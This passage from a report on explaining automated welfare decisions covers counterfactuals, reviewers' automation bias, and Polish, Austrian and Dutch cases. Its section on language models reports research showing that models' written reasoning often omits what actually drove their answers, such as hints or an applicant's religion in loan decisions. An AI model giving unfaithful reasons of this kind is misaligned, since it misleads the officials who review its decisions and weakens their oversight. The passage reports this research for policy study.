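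The corrected figure is still an estimate. Ms Kramer earns 27,000 euros, but the model would estimate 29,000. If she earned 31,000, deleting the match would get her a grant she wasn't entitled to. The official therefore still needs her payslips. Wachter and colleagues concede that if a person decides again and disregards the algorithm, an explanation of the first decision has no practical effect on the second.

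### Explanations that vary, and explanations that somebody picked

Some methods fit a simple line to the model's behaviour around the case being reviewed. Wachter and colleagues show how unstable this can be with an example in which the line through a single point on a curve slopes up or down depending on how much of the curve it has to cover. An official could therefore read that a higher rent raises the estimate or that it lowers it, even though the method and the household are the same.

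Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Rent, floor area and postcode are usually correlated, so an imitation of the income model could use the postcode where the model used the rent, and so give the wrong reason for a decision. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS might depend on race only through those correlations. If so, the scores could still be unfair, but correcting them would require a different change.

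Even when the figures are stable and correct, the authority can choose which one to give. It could truthfully say that the register match added 2,600 euros (on its own), 3,000 (its Shapley value) or 3,400 (the effect of deleting it). An authority defending its refusal might prefer the smallest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations of this kind have no single true version, so an interested provider can choose one that is hard to contest. The authority could limit this by committing to one method before any complaint arrives. The effect of deleting the match is probably the best choice for reviews, because the official wants to know how much the result would change without it.

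### Records of sources, versions and tests

A list of the records used for the estimate is most useful if it also shows how the authority linked each one to Ms Kramer. It might show that the software matched the register entry to her by first name and surname only, and that the person in the entry was born in 1961, while she was born in 1984.

But a household might have 300 such records, and nobody will check them all. Software could use counterfactuals to narrow the search by deleting each record in turn, rerunning the model and listing the records whose removal reverses the refusal. For Ms Kramer, the list would contain the earnings record and the register match, and the official would check where those two came from. The method would miss two wrong entries if each were enough to keep her above the limit, because deleting either one alone would not reverse the refusal.

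Wachter and colleagues say that, because models change, the organisation has to either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model so that it can compute them later. The ITEG does not require the organisation to do either.

Test results give the official a reason to doubt the figure. The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores along with a clear rationale. An official who saw "32,400 euros, give or take 4,000" would know that the true income could be below the limit. But such a range normally assumes that the inputs are correct. The model cannot detect that one of them describes another person, so it could report a narrow range and still be badly wrong about Ms Kramer.

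Trade secrets obstruct some of these routes more than others. A list of data sources reveals little about how a supplier's model works. According to Wachter and colleagues, a moderate number of counterfactuals also reveals much less than the code would. A readable model is the hardest to keep secret, and Rudin notes that this gives suppliers a reason to make their models complicated. Outsiders may be unable to run a proprietary system, so much depends on the contract. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), which focuses on child welfare offices, warns that restrictive procurement contracts can make it difficult for staff to get information about a model. An authority that wants reruns should write them into the contract.

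### Language models that give their own reasons

An office might give an application to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and ask for a recommendation with an explanation in ordinary prose. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Officials can read both texts, but either may not reflect what produced the answer.

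Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by slipping a hint into the question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason mentioned such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that these models still do better than models without that training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as varying with the model and the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. The model is more likely to need it for a long calculation than for a quick yes or no on an application.

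In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models tasks closer to office work, namely decisions on job applications, loans and university admissions. For each factor they suspected of influencing the decisions, they compared the decisions on two versions of the same application that differed only in that factor. Where the decision changed, they checked whether the model's reasoning cited the factor. They counted the influence as unstated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of these cases.

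In one test, researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair, it called the applicant's debt burden an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed the same debt in the other. For most of the other combinations of model and factor in the results, the model did cite the factor in its reasoning.

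A difference of 3.7 points means 370 decisions in every 10,000, but no official could find it by reading a single file, because each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same pattern in simulated hiring. When they added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent, and gave neutral-sounding reasons. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the exact figures may no longer hold. An authority would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

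Some stated reasons are easy to check against the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between short profiles and say what the rejected one lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. A caseworker can catch such an error, for instance if the model writes that Ms Kramer sent no payslips when she did. It is harder to tell whether a true reason influenced the choice. In one set of Rastogi's tests, adding a fact that really was missing shifted the choice more than adding an irrelevant one, but a second set of models showed no clear effect. *Position* (2026) describes a similar check, which changes the factors that a model called decisive and tests whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies.

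A language model may give different answers to the same question. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models rank households for homelessness services and found that two runs of the same model could produce markedly different rankings. An explanation of one run's ranking would then be of little use for another's. The variation depends partly on the model's settings. In Rastogi's tests, where the models always chose the most likely next word, they repeated all 1,264 original choices exactly. An authority that uses a language model should therefore save the prompt and settings along with the model version.

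Officials may also get less of this text in future. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model makes it reveal less of its reasoning in words. OpenAI's chief scientist answered that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*

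### What researchers can see inside a model

If the stated reasons are unreliable, one could examine the model's internal calculations instead, and researchers have made real progress in doing so. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced outputs back through individual neurons, the network's small computing units, without first training a separate model to break the neurons' activity down into more readable parts.

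Karvonen and Marks changed a model's internal activity to make it treat groups of applicants more equally. They measured the difference in its average activity between texts associated with two groups, such as male and female applicants. While the model was deciding whom to interview, they shifted its activity along the direction of that difference to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gap in interview rates to below 2.5 per cent in every test and usually below 1 per cent. In most cases, the model lost only a little general ability.

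*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a language model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from those words, and training rewards both for a close reconstruction. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

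A caseworker can't use any of this at present. It requires access to the model's internals, which an authority that rents a model usually lacks, and specialists who can confirm the findings by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of its earlier tools are complex. The readable descriptions are easier to follow, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they usually get the theme right and can get the specifics wrong, for example by naming a king whom the text never mentions. For Ms Kramer, a description might correctly refer to a second income but invent the employer, and the official needs to know the real employer to find out whose income it is.

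These methods are better suited to suppliers and auditors, who can look for faults before an authority uses the model and confirm any they find with ordinary tests.

### Which method serves which power

| Power | Most useful method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | A counterfactual, with the records it refers to | Whether those records are correct, which the person often knows |
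| Review | Records of sources, and a rerun without the disputed item | The person's true income, if other evidence is poor |
| Override | A readable model, or a list of refusals that depend on a single record | Errors in the model that affect many inputs slightly |
| Shut-off | Test results for different groups, with a log of versions | Whether a particular refusal is wrong |

The counterfactual also comes closest to what the Court of Justice suggested in Dun & Bradstreet, so an authority may have to prepare one for the applicant anyway.

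Officials can use the rerun to find decisions to override before anyone complains. Out of 10,000 refusals, software might find 600 that would become approvals if one register entry were removed, and in 90 of those the entry might have been matched by name alone. An official could check those 90 files, including Ms Kramer's, in a few days. This takes some programming and computing time but no new research.

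The table leaves out attribution because reruns do better on each task. Attribution can still help a developer notice that a model relies heavily on something odd. If an office shows it to caseworkers, it should tell them on the screen not to subtract the figures. A reviewer can use a language model's stated reasons as a list of claims to check against the file, but they are not evidence that nothing else influenced the result.

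To help decide on a shut-off, an authority can put its own income model through the kind of test that Arcuschin and colleagues used. Staff would replace applicants' rare surnames with common ones, repeat the register matching and count how many approvals turn into refusals.

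## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

Reviewing a system's decisions can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose a system refuses a heating grant to 1,000 households, and 100 of the refusals are wrong. An official reviews all 1,000, catches 30 per cent of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 5 per cent of the correct ones. The review corrects 30 decisions and makes 45 others wrong, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 885.

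| Reviewer | Wrong refusals caught | Correct refusals reversed | Right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Catches 30%, wrongly reverses 5% | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly reverses 5% | 60 | 45 | 915 |
| Catches 20%, wrongly reverses 2% | 20 | 18 | 902 |

The last row could describe the first official after the authority adds an explanation that makes the system's results more convincing. The total rises from 885 to 902 because the official interferes less. This would count as a success in a study that measured only accuracy, although ten more households go without a grant they are entitled to.

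The result also depends on how many refusals are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, the official must catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they wrongly reverse correct refusals, or review won't reduce the number of errors. If only 30 are wrong, an official who wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the correct refusals introduces more errors than they correct, even if they catch all 30. Review does better when it is limited to objections, because people who object are more likely to have been wrongly refused. If half of 100 contested refusals are wrong, an official who catches 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the correct refusals raises the number of right outcomes from 50 to about 62.

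So a reviewer has to tell wrong results from right ones, not just disagree more often. Psychologists measure this ability with d′ ("d-prime"), which is the catch rate minus the false-reversal rate after both are converted to positions on a bell curve. Someone who reverses refusals at random scores 0. The three officials in the table score about 1.1, 1.9 and 1.2, so the convincing explanation has barely improved the official's judgement.

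### Caseworkers with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21.

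Caseworkers who saw the chatbot's suggestions got 70 per cent of the answers right on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who worked unaided, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38 per cent without a suggestion, 73 per cent with a correct one and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Caseworkers in the control group got 75 per cent of these right, but those who saw a wrong suggestion got only about 30 per cent. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by about 45, so a chatbot would have to be right more than 81 per cent of the time to improve accuracy on easy questions. On hard questions, the same calculation gives a threshold of only 17 per cent. The figure for easy questions is rough, since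 there were only four of them, but it suggests that an office should be cautious about showing advice on matters its staff already know.

Caseworkers could not judge how accurate the chatbot was. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and its actual accuracy was 0.04. They also rejected many correct suggestions, so even when the chatbot was always right, they answered only 65 per cent of the hard questions correctly.

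These caseworkers advise applicants but do not decide applications, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An official reviewing Ms Kramer's refusal, by contrast, could read her payslips. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unprompted overrides, where the official has little besides the system's result and their own knowledge, than about reviews where the applicant has sent proof.

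*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reform aimed only at reducing automation bias could lead people to reject correct advice even more often.

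### Reviewers who knew about the flaw

People can know what is wrong with a system and still let it influence them. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay.

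One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 received recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The screen showed how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant, and the researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

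The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. When they decided alone, they tended to favour women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. But even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

This counts somewhat against the view that officials can correct a system once they understand it, since these participants had both a warning and an explanation. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because everyone with a model saw them. Participants also had little financial reason to resist the discriminatory model. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and following either model would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. In interviews,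 professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, though people may defer too much to both.

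The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of who or what made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer with this tendency might question an income estimate for one applicant but accept the same estimate for another because of her surname, and this would not show up in an average override rate.

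Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If they are right, awareness can reduce selective adherence, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

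### What explanations change

A study can show whether explanations help reviewers only if it reports separately how people respond to correct and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for explanations in ordinary language. Participants followed correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases with an explanation and 69.9 per cent without one. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with an explanation and 40.0 per cent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

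If officials reviewed the 1,000 refusals in this way, about 669 outcomes would be right without explanations and 709 with them. All of that gain would come from reversing 42 fewer correct refusals, since officials with explanations would catch two fewer wrong ones. Their d′ would be 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, both poor. The experiment used a different task, so the totals are only an illustration, but the pattern matches the last row of the table.

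Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49.8 per cent before they saw it and 48.8 per cent after. Both figures were below the AI's accuracy, which participants had learned was about 76 per cent.

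Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies of explanations, the AI alone would have done better than the teams of people and AI. Researchers had taken those studies as evidence that explanations were valuable, because the teams did better than people alone. In one study, which involved predicting someone's income category, people alone were right 65 per cent of the time, the AI 75 per cent and the team 73 per cent. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the more accurate AI would produce that result.

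Bansal and colleagues picked tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy over showing only how confident the AI was. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

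The researchers also tried highlighting evidence both for and against the AI's answer. In a pilot with beer reviews, this made people less inclined to accept wrong answers, presumably because they kept reading past the first convincing sentence, but it did not raise overall accuracy. The models were older and simpler than today's, and the participants were online workers, but the 2026 results with newer systems are similar.

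Professionals have not done clearly better. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes tests of a predictive policing tool with 12 police officers and 180 laypeople. No form of explanation led them to trust the tool appropriately, and many found their existing beliefs confirmed. The sample of officers is too small to say much about the police in general. In medicine, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2023 randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

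*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. It tests a chatbot that attaches citations to its claims about data, and each citation opens the steps and results of the analysis behind the claim. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with citations than without any explanation. Showing the program code instead was less helpful for spotting incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to check. The participants rated claims but made no decisions, so the study doesn't show whether citations would change what an official does.

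Ease of checking may explain why the results differ. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A caseworker would find it hard to check an attribution of 3,000 euros to "register data", but could spot a wrong year of birth in a register entry within seconds by comparing it with Ms Kramer's own details. On this evidence, an authority would do better to show officials the records behind an estimate.

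### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scales. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, working with it improved their results, but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI.

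In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work to cover 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for the papers and compile the results. They found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

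Explanations look better here, since people with AI gained more over people alone in experiments where the AI's output came with an explanation. But this compares different experiments, which may also differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as something to research further. The gain could also come from people accepting more of a good system's advice, as in the income study, so it does not establish that they caught more of its errors.

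Dividing the work between people and the system was associated with better results against both standards. For the heating grant, an authority might let the model estimate incomes and have officials check doubtful register matches, which they can do better than a system that confuses people with the same name. This makes better use of officials' knowledge than asking them to judge the finished estimate.

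### Deciding before seeing the estimate

One remedy for automation bias is to ask people for their own decision before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which doing so reduced over-reliance. An official would enter Ms Kramer's income from her payslips before the screen showed the system's figure of 32,400 euros.

Reviewers who make their own judgement before seeing the system's can still be influenced by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments by pathology experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 cases, they moved their estimate across a 25 per cent threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The experts kept to their own judgement most of the time, but their changes left nine more assessments on the wrong side of the threshold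 than before.

Making a first decision can also make people less willing to change their answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence in their first answer was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation. This reluctance can preserve wrong answers as well as right ones. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* cites, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, though neither order automatically did better than the AI alone.

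The main drawback is the amount of work, because an official who works out every income from documents does the whole job without the system. That much work is reasonable for an AI objection, but hardly for every refusal.

### Showing uncertainty and giving warnings

Telling people how sure the system is has produced only modest results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it was more certain, but explanations of its uncertainty made no difference to how often they followed wrong advice. Participants also said they used explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent), even though careful reading mattered most when it was wrong.

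Gosciak and colleagues add that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and language models make mistakes on the same questions.

Under the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, and the easiest way to encourage this is a warning on the screen. Gosciak and colleagues found little evidence in earlier research that warnings work, and caution that they may also reduce trust in accurate suggestions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fairly direct test of warnings, participants who read that the generic model could lead them to discriminate followed it as much as others followed the fair model.

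### Training, time and accountability

Evidence on training is mostly indirect. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but they are highly selected and may have differed from the public before any training. In *LLMs in social services*, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy.

Experience with AI may help people catch its errors with some displays but not others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examines cases where the AI wrongly disagreed with a participant's first choice. With a written explanation, people without experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3 per cent of the time, and people with experience 36.9 per cent. The experienced group switched most often when shown bar charts, at 59.0 per cent. An authority should therefore test its staff with the screen they will use, because a general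 course on AI may not prepare them for it.

The pathology experts gave up correct judgements in favour of wrong AI advice in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without a time limit, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger under time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An authority creates the same obstacle if its officials can accept an estimate with one click but have to fill in a form to override it.

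There is less evidence about the effect of accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it, along with the task and the interface, among the factors with which automation bias appears to vary. Its effect probably depends largely on what people have to answer for. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals' pay depended on the performance of the applicants they chose, which did not make them guard against discrimination. A caseworker whose manager counts closed files has a reason to accept estimates, but would have a reason to read them if the manager rechecked a random sample of those accepted. This is a guess about how offices work, but it would be easy to test.

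### What laboratory tasks leave out

Many participants in these experiments had no stake in the task and knew little about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend to online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Studies in which experts did tasks close to their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The experiments may therefore overstate how readily an experienced caseworker would accept a system's errors.

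Other differences between experiments and real work make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so they plant many, up to 21 in 45 in the caseworker experiment. An official who sees one wrong refusal in 30 has far less reason to stay alert. Researchers also know the correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers often have no agreed correct answer to check against, for instance when the provider of a hiring system and the employer using it understand fairness differently.

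Officials in a trial also work under unusually good conditions. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, had eight officials in Colorado draft follow-up questions on 200 old claims for unemployment benefit. The officials alternated weekly between working with and without a language model. All eight called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know who had written which draft saw no clear improvement.

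The reviewers preferred the drafts that officials wrote unaided during the trial to the ones the office had originally sent, by 56 per cent to 26 per cent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the officials may have been unusually skilled, may have benefited from having no backlog and seeing the facts laid out more clearly, or may have taken extra care because they were in a study. Any of these would make officials look like a better safeguard in a test than they are in their ordinary work.

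Tests also end before people form habits. The Los Angeles chatbot also had a 14-week pilot in real work. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline, so adoption needed continuing support from the organisations.

Experiments inside working offices are rarer, and one had encouraging results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in an American child protection service, where workers decide which reports to investigate. When workers had access to an algorithm's predictions, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. Because these workers were choosing what to investigate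 and could draw on their own knowledge of the reports, they were better placed than an official who receives a finished refusal and has to guess whether anything is wrong with it.

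## What happened when officials could overrule or stop a system

Staff at Polish job centres could override the results of a profiling system. According to labour ministry figures from 2015, they had changed 0.58 per cent of them. Court rulings and official inquiries in Austria, the Netherlands and Australia describe other systems that officials could, at least on paper, correct or stop.

### Poland: 58 changes in 10,000 profiles

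From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people in Poland into three profiles, based on the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from data already in the system, such as age and length of unemployment, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. According to GISWatch, each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and the total determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third could not use the regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the special ones meant for them.

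Counsellors could change a profile, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes three things that discouraged them: they had to type a justification, the software warned them that it registered every change, and the ministry could inspect the entries. About half of the counsellors (49.3 per cent) had changed a profile at least once. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so changing 0.58 per cent of profiles works out at one or two changes each.

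Staff rarely overrode the system, but they don't seem to have thought its results were good. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Lack of time is probably a better explanation for the low override rate. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted four minutes at most, which left about 15 seconds for each of the counsellor's questions.

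The override rate also doesn't measure most of the influence counsellors had. They entered two thirds of the answers, and the prescribed options often didn't fit. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. The ministry had told counsellors to hide the list of options to prevent gaming, so the people they interviewed couldn't correct a badly chosen answer.

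So staff were steering results all the time, but the log of changed profiles did not show it. An authority that counts only overrides would miss this. It would also need to recheck some interviews.

Secrecy in this case mainly harmed the unemployed. The ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016, and they could not appeal against their profiles. Counsellors had only four minutes, and an explanation on the screen would have given them more to read in that time.

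The human rights commissioner eventually took the system to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, arguing mainly that parliament should have specified in a statute which data the tool could use. The tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), a unanimous ruling of 6 June, struck down the provision on data but let it remain in force for up to 12 more months. The judges also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The system ended in 2019 because its data rules were not set out in a statute. The tribunal never decided whether counsellors had any real control over the system.

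### Austria: whether advisers would really have decided

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned a similar system called AMAS. It calculated the probability that a jobseeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period, using data such as age group, gender, education, health and care duties. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the AMS wanted to concentrate support on the middle group. All advisers were to use AMAS from 1 January 2021, but in August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless it had a suitable legal basis by then.

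The advisers would have been much better placed than the Polish counsellors. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* lists what they could see and change:

- They received a detailed explanation of each classification.
- They could ask an "AMAS representative" in the regional office for a plausibility check.
- They could correct the value, and the system could not overwrite the correction.

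They also had to interview every jobseeker, which gave them information that the model lacked. AMAS did not account for motivation, debts or housing, and it recorded education at only three levels. The model was a regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, so it was far less opaque than a large neural network.

Polish counsellors had to justify disagreeing with the system, while Austria's AMS tracked corrections to find advisers who routinely accepted its system's values. A caseworker who is unsure about a result will probably act differently under these two arrangements, even with the same formal power to overrule it and the same explanation.

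The courts took five years to settle whether the advisers really made the decisions. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS, because internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. The data protection authority had warned that shorter consultations might lead advisers to adopt the computed values routinely. The court said this was a separate question from whether the processing was lawful.

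Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. It held that an adviser's final say does not settle the matter, since the bank in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and instructions might show that a classification did not rest *solely* on AMAS, but the AMAS value could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers were to consider or how much these counted, so the higher court sent the case back.

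On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. This time it found that the advisers' involvement was substantive, with "no indications" that they would treat the AMAS value as decisive. It allowed no further ordinary appeal, but Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one. It is unclear whether the authority did.

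The 2025 ruling is weaker evidence about advisers' behaviour than it looks, because it relied heavily on training, instructions and planned controls, and AMAS never became compulsory nationwide. The AMS (2019) had put the model's accuracy at about 80 or 85 per cent, depending on the target, and said that combining it with advisers' corrections would "certainly" give the best results. At 80 per cent, 2,000 forecasts in every 10,000 are wrong. If Austrian advisers had intervened as rarely as Polish counsellors, they would have changed 58 of those 10,000. They might well have changed many more under better working conditions, but nobody had the chance to measure this.

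### The Netherlands: a high score without a reason

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the strongest case for the view that officials need to understand a system. The tax authorities used a risk classification model that scored benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). High-scoring applications went to a civil servant for manual review. But the civil servant received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

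A reviewer in that position knows that something may be wrong with a family's application, but not what. A reviewer who knew that the reason was a mismatch between the childcare hours claimed and the parents' working hours could compare two documents and close the case. One who knew that the reason was the applicant's nationality could recognise that it was irrelevant to whether the application was correct. The model did use nationality, and it gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the benefits office's use of this information and concluded in July 2020 that part of that use was unlawful and discriminatory.

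The model also adapted over time. If officials investigate one group more often, they will find more mistakes in that group, including harmless ones, and a model that learns from these findings will flag the group even more often. A reviewer who handles one file at a time can't see this happening. Explanations could have revealed that nationality was a factor, but only figures for whole groups would have shown this feedback loop.

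It is unclear how often reviewers cleared a family that the model had flagged. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* reports that officials suspended benefits for many of the others during the investigation, and that these families could face heavy fines. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some lost their homes.

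The score doesn't explain all of this. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the report of a parliamentary inquiry (December 2020), examined the harsh way in which the authorities and courts applied the law. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Suppose a family received 9,000 euros and could not prove it had paid its own contribution of 400 euros. An official who knew exactly why the model had flagged the family would still have demanded all 9,000 back.

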